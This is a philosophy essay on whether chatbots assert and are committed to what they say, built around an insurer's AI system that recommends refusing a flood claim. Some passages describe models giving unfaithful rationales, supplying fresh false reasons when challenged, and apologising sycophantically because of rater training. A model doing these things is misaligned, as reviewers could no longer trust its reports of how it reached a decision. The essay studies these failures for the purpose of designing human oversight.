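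*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the three conditions behind this verdict. The people who talk to a speaker must keep track of its credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their assessments, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and some chatbots may be sensitive to these assessments because developers use human ratings to shape their behaviour. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for Google's LaMDA or DeepMind's Sparrow, because these systems have no interests.

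A thought experiment about a thermometer is meant to show why interests matter. The thermometer has a button for reporting wrong readings, and after enough reports it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to people's assessments of its reliability, but it seems absurd to say that they have punished it or that it asserts the temperature.

The thermometer is a good argument against treating every response to feedback as a response to sanctions. But its lack of interests may not be why it asserts nothing, since it also can't explain a reading, answer an objection or tell a forecast from a joke. Williams and Bayne suggest that as a device gains more of these abilities, it becomes less obvious that it asserts nothing. Butlin and Viebahn's verdict also depends on what it takes to have interests. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and neither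 is easy to establish from its answers.

### Partial speakers

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, since a false sentence worries people when it answers a factual question but not when it appears in a short story the chatbot writes. Third, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw claims much as people do, though imperfectly.

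Williams and Bayne consider the objections to this view that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, an ability to reason about other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. They answer that most of these objections show only that chatbots have the relevant features to a limited degree. For example, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. Williams and Bayne consider such states somewhat like beliefs.

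Williams and Bayne therefore call chatbots "proto-asserters", a category they also apply to young children. When a toddler's parents ask what she did today and she says "zoo!", she seems to be telling them something, though she may only partly understand the word and has little idea of speakers' obligations to their hearers. They don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) object that promising and asserting don't come in degrees. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because it implies that there is a moment when a child begins to assert. But even if the capacity to assert comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that responsibility does. A toddler who says "zoo!" after a day at the beach doesn't have to defend what she said. Chatbots may be like her in this respect, able to inform people without being committed to anything, so the middle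 position leaves open whether they are committed to what they say.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more open to machine speech. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find out from the individual calculations, since the same initial program could have learned to predict people's favourite films if its developers had trained it on different data. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in facts outside the machine, such as its causal history. SmartCredit learned from millions of cases that human assessors had scored. If this kind of history can give an output its content, the number can be about Lucie even though SmartCredit has no thoughts about her.

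According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever also suspect that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on humans, and expect that a more abstract notion would fit machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a notion nor show that it would be better than existing ones. This matters especially for commitment, because the score can mean that Lucie is a poor risk without SmartCredit having to defend it to her, just as a map can be wrong about a road without being answerable for the error.

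### Chatbot speech as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless. On most leading theories, words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions, the conventions the speaker follows, or causal links between their words and things in the world. Mallory argues that current chatbots meet none of these conditions. Yet a person who asks a chatbot for the capital of Burkina Faso and reads "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

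Mallory proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as a dagger if the audience imagines it as one, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Such games can also teach people about the real world. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone on a map more easily when told that it is on the arch. Similarly, the handler can use the text to learn about the file by imagining a speaker who tells her that the water came from a river.

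Users can talk to a machine without being deluded if they are only imagining a listener. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, his simple imitation of a psychotherapist. He thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that imagining a listener would explain the behaviour of the secretary, who had watched him write the program, just as well.

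Williams and Bayne mainly object that fictionalism makes chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory treats a chatbot as only a better prop than a calculator, but they think its flexible use of language and belief-like states also bring it closer in substance to what human speakers can do. Another difficulty is that many users don't seem to be pretending. A patient who changes her dose because of a chatbot's answer is acting on a claim she takes to be true. Mallory could reply that someone who drives to Crotone after learning where it is on the Italian "boot" also acts on what she learned from a fiction. But the driver knows that the boot is a fiction, and the patient may not know this about her adviser.

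### Giving one's word

If chatbots can be informative without being speakers, they may pass on knowledge differently from people. Testimony is a claim that someone accepts on the word of whoever makes it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models cannot give their word, because they do not cooperate as human speakers do at their best.

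A cooperative speaker considers what her hearer is trying to find out and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition "discursive respect". The hearer benefits from it and would be taking advantage of the speaker if he gave nothing in return, so he owes her the same respect. Almotahari holds that nobody owes such respect to current language models. It follows that the models don't have it, because if they did, people would owe it to them in return. He reserves the term "assertion" for the way of passing on knowledge that cooperation makes possible, so he concludes that these models can't assert.

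One reply is that a machine could do the same job without the attitude. Passengers can learn which gate to go to from an airport announcement, whether an employee or a computer produces it. Almotahari answers that passengers may learn from the computer's announcement in another way, perhaps as they would from a reliable clock. People can learn the time from a clock even though it makes no commitment to being right.

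The most doubtful step in Almotahari's argument is the inference from people owing chatbots no respect to chatbots having none for their users. Someone who thinks chatbots take account of their users' goals could accept the rule about returning respect and conclude that people do owe chatbots something. Almotahari needs to be more confident that people owe chatbots nothing than his opponent is that chatbots cooperate. Human testimony doesn't always involve respect either. A hostile witness may tell the truth only because a court compels him, and the jury still learns from his word. Almotahari can set this case aside because he is concerned with ideal examples of assertion, but the witness is as committed to his statement as a friendlier one would be, so a lack of respect doesn't show a lack of commitment.

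### Who answers for a chatbot's claims?

Perhaps someone other than the AI system makes the commitment. In 2013, Philip Nickel compared speaking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. Her father is responsible for the request, although she says the words. On this proxy view, a company speaks through its chatbot. The view is most plausible where an organisation adopts whatever the system produces, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines.

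The proxy account fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because nobody has decided what the chatbot will say. Williams and Bayne add that the word "proxy" covers two roles. A messenger who reads out a script asserts nothing, but chatbots do more than read scripts. A representative who chooses his own words does make claims, at least about what his client thinks. If a chatbot is like this representative, all the doubts about its understanding and its norms apply again.

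Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that when a chatbot speaks as a proxy, sometimes nobody is answerable for what it says. He imagines an advanced version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If she orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa was only an intermediary. But suppose she asks Alexa to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and she comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon can say that the product is working as advertised and still has to learn, and Amazon neither controlled nor predicted the failure. A speaker who undertakes to do something owes it to a particular person, but here nobody seems to owe her anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

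The gap differs from the more familiar one with self-driving cars, where the whole community may want to hold someone responsible for a death. Critics of the familiar gap say that some of these deaths are accidents and nobody is to blame. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because people can't describe a conversation with a chatbot without words like "promise" and "statement", which imply that someone has a responsibility. He thinks we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't speak and that we have no words for what they do.

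That choice is too narrow. A description can be useful without being literally true, as when drivers say that a satnav "told" them to turn left but don't hold it responsible for the route. Löhr's two options also leave out Mallory's make-believe and Williams and Bayne's proto-assertion as ways of describing chatbots. His case is strongest for a personal assistant that changes after its owner has bought it. It is much weaker for the flood claim, because the insurer chose the system and adopts the refusal as its own by sending the letter. Telling the family that the software is still learning would not excuse the insurer.

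### Do models know what assertion requires?

A machine's behaviour might still help to settle whether it is a speaker. A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 may show how. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and then she says that she doesn't. The oddness disappears if she is only reading the words aloud.

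In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models recognise this. The models judged statements by a fictional speaker called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, they accepted such sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentence made little difference. But acceptance rose when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment. The increase was 53 percentage points on average for models that reasoned before answering, and 40 points without reasoning. For coherent sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

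So the models can distinguish asserting from reading aloud. The researchers then asked whether they do this by working out what Robin must have in mind. They used a standard model of communication, in which a listener who hears an utterance u judges how likely it is that the speaker is in state s by

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here P(s) is how likely state s was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that state is to say sentence u. If a speaker in some state would never say u, S(u | s) is zero, and a listener who hears it should rule that state out.

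Each language model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. The two sets of ratings often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a claim is true but still believes it is false, like someone who has read a glass walkway's safety report and is sure the walkway will break. Most models' ratings implied that she would say the walkway isn't safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, many of the same models treated this situation as possible.

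Each model ran with and without reasoning, and the ratings agreed in every situation in only 4 of these 24 combinations. Models did worse with reasoning. Of the situations they should have ruled out, they kept between 2 and 34 per cent without reasoning, depending on the family, and between 27 and 58 per cent with it. Some of these mismatches could come from how the researchers turned graded ratings into yes-or-no verdicts. But the reasoning traces also suggest that models recalled a rule, since more than 89 per cent of traces in two of the families mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

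The study's stated limitations are that a trace may misrepresent how a model reached its judgment and that larger commercial models might do better. A more important limitation for the question of commitment is that every judgment was about Robin. A person can know exactly when a promise binds someone else and still break her own. The study therefore tests whether models know what assertion requires of a speaker, but not whether they treat their own claims as binding.

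### What happens under challenge

A more direct test would be to challenge a model's stated reason and see whether it defends the reason, drops it or changes the subject. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots meet the usual expectations "to an impressive degree", but don't measure this. In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, and when the user corrects it to Canberra, the model apologises and agrees. It might repeat the mistake in a new conversation. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result, but Leighton plausibly explains the apology as a result of training. Human raters prefer answers that admit mistakes, so the model learns that an apology is the likely response when a user objects.

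ChatGPT gave conflicting dates for Tesla's first car, and AI judges changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. These results suggest that models can be inconsistent, but neither measures commitment to a reason, because the user was asking ChatGPT for facts and the judges had no earlier verdict to maintain.

A good test would have to challenge both true and false premises, because a model that withdraws every challenged premise looks responsive even though its withdrawals don't depend on whether the premise is true. Suppose the handler challenges 100 false premises and 100 true ones from each of two systems, always by asking "Are you sure?". These invented figures show how often each system withdraws the premise. The last column gives d', counting the withdrawal of a false premise as a hit and of a true one as a false alarm.

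| | Withdraws false premises | Withdraws true premises | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 80% | 0.44 |
| System B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

System A corrects more of its mistakes, but mostly because it retracts almost any claim that is challenged. System B is much better at distinguishing the claims it can defend from those it can't. People couldn't rely on what someone told them if that person behaved like system A.

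The test should also check what happens to the conclusion once the reason for it is disproved. If the handler proves that the water came from a burst main, a speaker who recommended refusing the claim because of the river has to give another reason or stop recommending refusal. A system that apologises for its mistake about the river but repeats its recommendation without giving another reason has withdrawn the statement without accepting the consequences. The handler could also start a new conversation the next day to see whether the system blames the river again.

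### What consistent behaviour can prove

Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A system is norm-sensitive if it adjusts its behaviour to the norms of speech, for example by withdrawing a claim when someone refutes it. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises that the claim is her own and that she is answerable for it. Leighton thinks that current language models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. Their outputs can work as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who build, deploy and use the models. Monti (2026) reaches a similar view in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. On that theory, speakers who claim that something is true, right or sincerely meant draw on their relations to the world, to other people and to their own experience. Monti argues that chatbots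 lack these relations.

Leighton's argument contains a tension. He supports his view by pointing out that a model can defend an action in one conversation and reject it in the next, without any apparent pressure to reconcile the two. If such lapses count against responsibility, then a model that remembered its earlier claims and resolved conflicts between them should be at least somewhat closer to it. Yet he also says that better training can't close the gap, because responsibility requires a self-awareness that differs in kind from adjusting to norms. If responsibility does require this, the lapses are not the main evidence against it.

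How much consistent behaviour can prove therefore depends on the account of assertion.

| What assertion requires | What steady, discriminating behaviour under challenge would show |
|---|---|
| Commitment (Brandom, Marsili) | The system can do what discursive responsibility requires. It doesn't follow that anyone may blame it. |
| A governing norm (Williamson) | The system has an implicit grasp of the norm, which is enough on some versions but not on those that require deliberate acceptance. |
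| A capacity for belief (Williams) | The system has states that work somewhat like beliefs, which counts if beliefs are whatever plays that role. |
| Intentions about the hearer (Grice) | Very little, because a system could defend its claims without any idea of what its reader thinks. |
| Openness to sanctions (Butlin and Viebahn) | The system may be sensitive to its credibility. Nothing follows about whether losing credibility is bad for it. |

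A fictionalist would say that the same behaviour only makes the chatbot a more convincing character. On the proxy view, it would make the chatbot a more reliable representative of the company, but the company would be just as responsible for an unreliable one.

Inconsistent behaviour is limited evidence that a speaker was never committed to what it said. A witness who contradicts himself under cross-examination is in trouble because his first statement committed him. A commitment is an obligation, and people often fail to meet their obligations. A chatbot that drops a reason as soon as someone questions it may never have been committed to the reason, or it may have been committed and failed to defend it. We can call dropping the reason a failure only if we already know that the chatbot owed us a defence.

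## Which parts of a review depend on whether the system has commitments?

The claims handler can do much of her review without knowing whether the system is obliged to defend its reasons to her. Whether she needs to know depends on how she reads its two sentences, that the policy excludes river flooding and that the water came from a river. She can read them as an argument and judge whether they support the recommendation. If she can't find out where the water came from, she may have to take the second sentence as testimony. She can also read both as a report of how the system reached its recommendation and ask whether that report is faithful.

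### Arguments that nobody asserts

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes Michael Dummett, who says that a person who utters a sentence both expresses a thought and asserts that it is true. People can also express a thought without asserting it. For example, someone who says "If the water came from a river, the insurer can refuse" expresses the thought that the water came from a river, but doesn't assert it.

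Logic textbooks rely on the fact that readers can judge whether an argument is valid even if nobody asserts its premises. A student can correctly say that "All whales are fish, and all fish have scales, so all whales have scales" is valid, although neither the textbook's author nor anyone else believes the premises. Likewise, the people who judged syllogisms about cigarettes and police dogs would not have been helped by knowing who, if anyone, endorsed the premises.

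Frege held that people can infer only from premises they have judged to be true, so a handler who doubts the river premise can't infer anything from it. But she can judge whether the premises support the conclusion just by supposing they are true, without drawing the inference.

Human speakers don't ask for trust when they argue. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, cites Richard Moran's observation that people who argue for or demonstrate a claim assert it without giving any assurance that it is true. A mathematician who proves a theorem at the blackboard expects the audience to check each line, and the proof is just as good if she disowns it the next day.

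Commitment can still help the handler find out what the argument is. "The water came from a river" could mean that the river burst its banks or, as in the fire-crew case, that someone pumped water out of it. A colleague could tell her which he meant, and he would have to stick to it. The system might give a different answer each time, so she should write down the reading she is grading. The strength of the argument under that reading doesn't depend on anyone's commitment.

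### Taking the system's word

Suppose the handler can't open the archive that holds the surveyor's photographs, and has only the system's statement that the water came from a river. If a person had told her this, the assurance view of testimony says they would be offering her a special kind of reason to believe it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that a speaker makes a statement a reason to believe by openly taking responsibility for its truth. Edward Hinchman similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust.

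The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why they think this reason differs from evidence. Nobody can give an assurance without intending to, but a fingerprint at an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it.

On Schmitt's reading of Moran, assurance gives the hearer some reason to believe, and background conditions, such as the speaker's sincerity and care, determine whether that reason is a good one. If the system can't assume responsibility, it can't give the handler this kind of reason. She might still learn where the water came from, but only as she would from a gauge. Almotahari borrows Edward Craig's terms for this difference, calling a person who tells us something an informant and a clock an indicator.

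She would also have nobody to refer questions to. If the surveyor told her about the river and the family asks how she knows, she can say that he told her, and he has to justify the claim. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this epistemic buck-passing. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that chatbots leave people unexpectedly responsible for justifying what they were told. He adds that a hearer isn't entitled to a belief acquired from a chatbot, because the chatbot faces no enforceable consequences for being wrong. That seems too strong, since a gauge faces none either and people are entitled to rely on a good one.

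Other philosophers think that a speaker's reliability can justify a hearer's belief without any assurance. Jennifer Lackey imagines a friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open while a woman called Evelyn overhears. The friend has given Evelyn no assurance, but if Evelyn knows as much about the friend as you do, her belief seems just as well justified as yours. In another of Lackey's cases, Stella, a creationist teacher, tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read this in textbooks and doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her.

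Stella's case gives some support to the idea that people can learn from a machine without beliefs. But neither case shows that a source needs no commitments, because the friend gave an assurance to you, even if not to Evelyn, and Stella is presumably accountable to her school for what she teaches.

Schmitt instead objects that assuring is less like promising than Moran suggests. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, so the other person has good reason to rely on it, but Moran accepts that a careless assurance gives the hearer no good reason to believe it. If so, testimony is worth believing mostly because of the speaker's care and reliability, which the handler would want to know about in any case.

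The source's reliability may not be enough if the hearer knows nothing about it. Lackey also imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational without some reason to think such notebooks are accurate. Some philosophers let hearers presume that human speakers are truthful. Thomas Reid defended this presumption in the eighteenth century by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. That argument doesn't obviously extend to software, so the handler needs to look at the system's record.

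A system with a good overall record can still be unreliable on some types of claim. Suppose the system's statements about the source of the water matched the surveyors' findings in 480 of 500 past claims, or 96 per cent. Of these, 470 were ordinary floods, and the system was right about 465 of them. The other 30 involved a burst main or a fire crew near a river, and it was right about only 15. The handler should be 96 per cent confident if she knows nothing about the type of claim, but only 50 per cent confident if she learns that a fire crew was there.

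*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes the general problem that a source can be reliable on average without recognising the limits of its reliability in a particular case. In such a case, a good surveyor would say he wasn't sure.

### Reports of how the system decided

To find out whether the river led to the recommendation, the handler has to distinguish sincerity from accuracy. Suppose her colleague sincerely says he recommended refusal because of the river, and is ready to defend that reason. If he has turned down every claim from that postcode for a year, whatever the cause of the damage, his account is probably wrong. The threat of blame might make him more honest about his reasons, but it can't help him report a cause he hasn't noticed.

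A system without commitments can describe its own process correctly. A claims program that works through a list of written rules can print the number of the rule that led it to refuse a claim. The program has no beliefs to be sincere about, but the printout is faithful because applying the rule triggers the printing.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looks for a similar connection in language models' statements about themselves. She argues that such a statement is evidence for the state it reports only if, roughly, the words refer to that state (reference) and the state helps produce them (causation). One of her examples is the standard denial that a model is conscious, which was almost absent from the text that models first learned from but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used later. A model trained this way would probably deny being conscious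 whether or not it was.

Rationales could have the same problem. If the insurer's system learned from thousands of refusal letters that cite an exclusion, it might cite one whenever it recommends refusal, regardless of what led to the recommendation.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people treat AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning but dismiss their statements about inner states. Reviewers can test a system's report of how it reached an answer instead of simply trusting or dismissing it. For example, the handler can change the postcode and see whether the recommendation changes, whereas there is no agreed way to check whether a system has experiences.

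### Holding a speaker to an answer

People often test each other's reasons by asking more questions, which works partly because speakers are committed to their earlier answers. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models, anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible for them, so nobody had to test for the two separately.

Suppose the handler's colleague says the river caused the damage, and she shows him a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe. He then says the family reported the damage too late. When she finds that they phoned the same day, he says the policy had lapsed. Even before she checks this, she has learned that he gave up two reasons without wavering about refusing the claim, so those reasons probably weren't what persuaded him. She will also trust him less next time, which gives him a motive to be careful.

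A language model could give the same three answers, and she could draw the same conclusion about its reasons. But if it loses nothing by abandoning a reason, it can keep supplying new ones, each of which takes her time to check. Suppose all of them are false, and her checks miss a false reason one time in ten. The chance that she has accepted at least one after n independent checks is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The more reasons the reviewer asks for, the more likely she is to refuse the claim on a false ground. The chance is 10 per cent after one reason, 41 per cent after five and 65 per cent after ten.

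Contradictions are useful evidence even if the system has no commitments, as when ChatGPT gave two dates for Tesla's first car. The handler could look for them by asking in ten separate conversations where the water came from. If the system answers "a river" six times and "a burst main" four times, at least four of its answers are wrong. Ten matching answers would be less informative, because the system could have repeated the same mistake. A speaker with commitments would have to say which answer he stood by and explain the other, but here the handler has to find that out herself.

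### Can the insurer carry the commitment?

Once the insurer sends the refusal letter, it has adopted the rationale and has to defend it. Courts in some American states apply a doctrine called "mend the hold", which limits an insurer's freedom to refuse a claim on one ground and then defend the refusal in court on another.

But the handler can't use the insurer's commitment to the rationale as a reason to approve it, because that commitment will result from her approval.

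The company that sold the system could give her an assurance earlier. It would probably promise something about the error rate, for example that no more than 4 in 100 statements will be wrong. If it has to pay for mistakes, it has a motive to prevent them, which may make the system more reliable. But she can't tell from that promise whether this statement is one of the wrong ones. Schlangen similarly says that people's ability to retrain a chatbot or stop using it gives only some accountability "in aggregate". Making a chatbot a legal person would still leave the responsibility with people such as its company's chief executive, and he thinks none of them seems willing to accept it.

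The system could also cite the surveyor's report, and so refer the handler to someone who can answer for the claim. Schlangen objects that a chatbot's attributions are just as unreliable as its other claims, but they can be much easier to check. Finding out whether page 12 of the report mentions a river takes a minute, while inspecting the house would take most of a day.

Both companies can test how the system responds to changes in the file and take responsibility for doing the tests properly. But vouching for a report of the system's process does not make the report accurate.

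### The same text under a different label

Readers may judge a rationale differently just because they think a machine wrote it. This can be reasonable when they have to rely on the source for the facts, but not when they are judging whether the reasons given support the conclusion.

In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed dialogues to 199 people in the United Kingdom. In each dialogue, one person passed on an argument to another, such as an argument for taking a stomach drug called Celunova. GPT-4 had written all the arguments, but the labels named different sources. Participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the listener was to follow the advice.

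| Topic | AI | AI trained on the topic | Average citizen | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

Celunova doesn't exist, so nobody could have known anything about it beforehand, and some of the discount for arguments labeled as AI is defensible. For example, one argument told the story of Maria, a teacher whose stomach problems disappeared. A citizen might know such a person, but an AI system might well have invented her. This probably doesn't explain the whole discount, because the researchers found no clear sign in health or finance that labels mattered less for statistical arguments than for stories. But each group had only about 25 people, and they were predicting someone else's reaction.

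*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and it arose because readers assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. They may have wanted a person to take responsibility for the headline, or only to have checked it.

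*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people accepted a conclusion. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. GPT-4o had written the messages, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and the third nothing about the author.

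The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, the increase was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although about nine in ten people believed the label they saw. But the interval doesn't rule out a reduction of almost 30 per cent of the average increase. Gallegos and colleagues note in the 2026 version that both labels also mentioned expertise, so a plain "AI-generated" label might work differently.

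Other results are also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people rated an adviser less competent when they learned it was an AI system, but their ratings of the advice and their intention to use it didn't change. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a helpful track record made a language model more persuasive, but not human advisers. People would behave roughly this way if they treated the model as an instrument and judged it by its record.

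These studies measured persuasion or belief in facts. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring judgments of support. After a brief introduction to logical fallacies, 505 people in the United States rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four labels, or none, on every comment.

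| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged about 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. The gap between comments with and without a fallacy was therefore about 1.4 points without a label but only 0.5 with the human label. The human label seems to have made readers less sensitive to flaws rather than more lenient overall, because leniency should have raised ratings of the good comments too. Readers also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human as the main author.

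Nahar and colleagues' participants rated unlabelled comments lower than those labelled as either AI or human, which is hard to explain. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message and 31 per cent thought AI had. If Nahar and colleagues' participants were similarly divided, their ratings of unlabelled comments should have fallen between those for the two labels. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

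Responses to the mixed labels suggest that readers cared more about where the ideas came from than about whether a person could answer for them. Participants took "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a person had refined. That person could well answer for the result, yet this label raised ratings of flawed comments hardly more than the AI label did. But none of the labels mentioned responsibility, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a rationale written by a machine and signed by a named surveyor.

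## How can a review be designed so that agreement does not stand in for quality?

Even if a named surveyor signs a rationale, the handler may grade it by whether she would refuse the claim herself. Her employer can try to prevent this by changing what she sees first, which questions she answers, or which rationales she receives. Most of these changes aim to protect her judgment of how well the rationale supports its conclusion. But most of the evidence comes from people who judged whether an answer was right, and much of it does not involve AI rationales.

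### What a successful redesign would change

To find out whether a change works, the insurer has to compare its handlers' ratings from before and after it. Suppose the handlers rate from 1 to 7 how well each rationale's premises support its conclusion, and also say whether they agree with the conclusion. An independent panel has sorted the rationales into good and bad. The average ratings below are invented.

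| | Conclusion the handler agrees with | Conclusion she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good rationale | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Bad rationale | 5.0 | 3.5 |

quality effect = (6.0 + 4.5)/2 − (5.0 + 3.5)/2 = 1.0

agreement effect = (6.0 + 5.0)/2 − (4.5 + 3.5)/2 = 1.5

A bad rationale for a conclusion the insurer's handlers agree with scores higher than a good rationale for one they disagree with. If the insurer passed every kind of rationale that averages above 4.75, it would pass all rationales for conclusions its handlers agreed with, good or bad, and no others.

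The insurer now tries two new review forms.

| | Old form | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, agreed | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Good, rejected | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Bad, agreed | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Bad, rejected | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Quality effect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Agreement effect | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both forms reduce the agreement effect from 1.5 to 0.3. With form A, good rationales outscore bad ones whichever side they take. Form B just moves each rating four fifths of the way towards 4.75, so the rationales stay in the same order and the insurer would pass the same ones.

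The harm from form B depends on how much individual ratings vary. Suppose ratings in each cell have a standard deviation of 1. With the old form, a randomly chosen good rationale outscores a bad one for the same conclusion about 76 per cent of the time. With form B, this falls to 56 per cent, which is close to chance. If the variation had also shrunk by four fifths, the handlers would only be using less of the scale. Form B would then separate good rationales from bad as well as the old form did, but it would be no improvement, because agreement would still count for one and a half times as much as quality.

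A small audit could easily miss such a loss. With n independent ratings in each cell, the standard error of the change in either effect is √(2/n), which is about 0.28 for 25 ratings. The fall of 1.2 in the agreement effect would be clear, but a fall of 0.3 in the quality effect could well be due to chance. The insurer would need about 200 ratings per cell to detect it reliably.

The same point applies when reviewers accept or reject AI advice instead of rating it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Becoming harder to persuade is not enough to meet this definition.

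### Recording the reviewer's view first

To run this audit, the insurer needs to know which conclusions each handler agrees with. Asking before she reads the system's answer is safest, because the answer may otherwise shape the view she reports.

Many organisations never ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In Catalonia, for example, officials see an assessment by a program called RisCanvi of whether a prisoner will reoffend, and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2 per cent of the time.

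Agudo and colleagues tested the order of these steps with invented court cases. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and it was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Some participants saw its assessment before judging the case themselves, and others saw it afterwards. Across both experiments, the wrong assessment reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it first.

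Agudo and colleagues also describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people identified which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI answer did better than those who saw it first, though some still followed it.

Recording a reviewer's judgment before they read the rationale may also preserve their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them admit ignorance somewhat more often, but it did not detectably weaken the effect of the advice. A form that offers "can't tell" only after the reviewer has read the rationale may therefore offer it too late.

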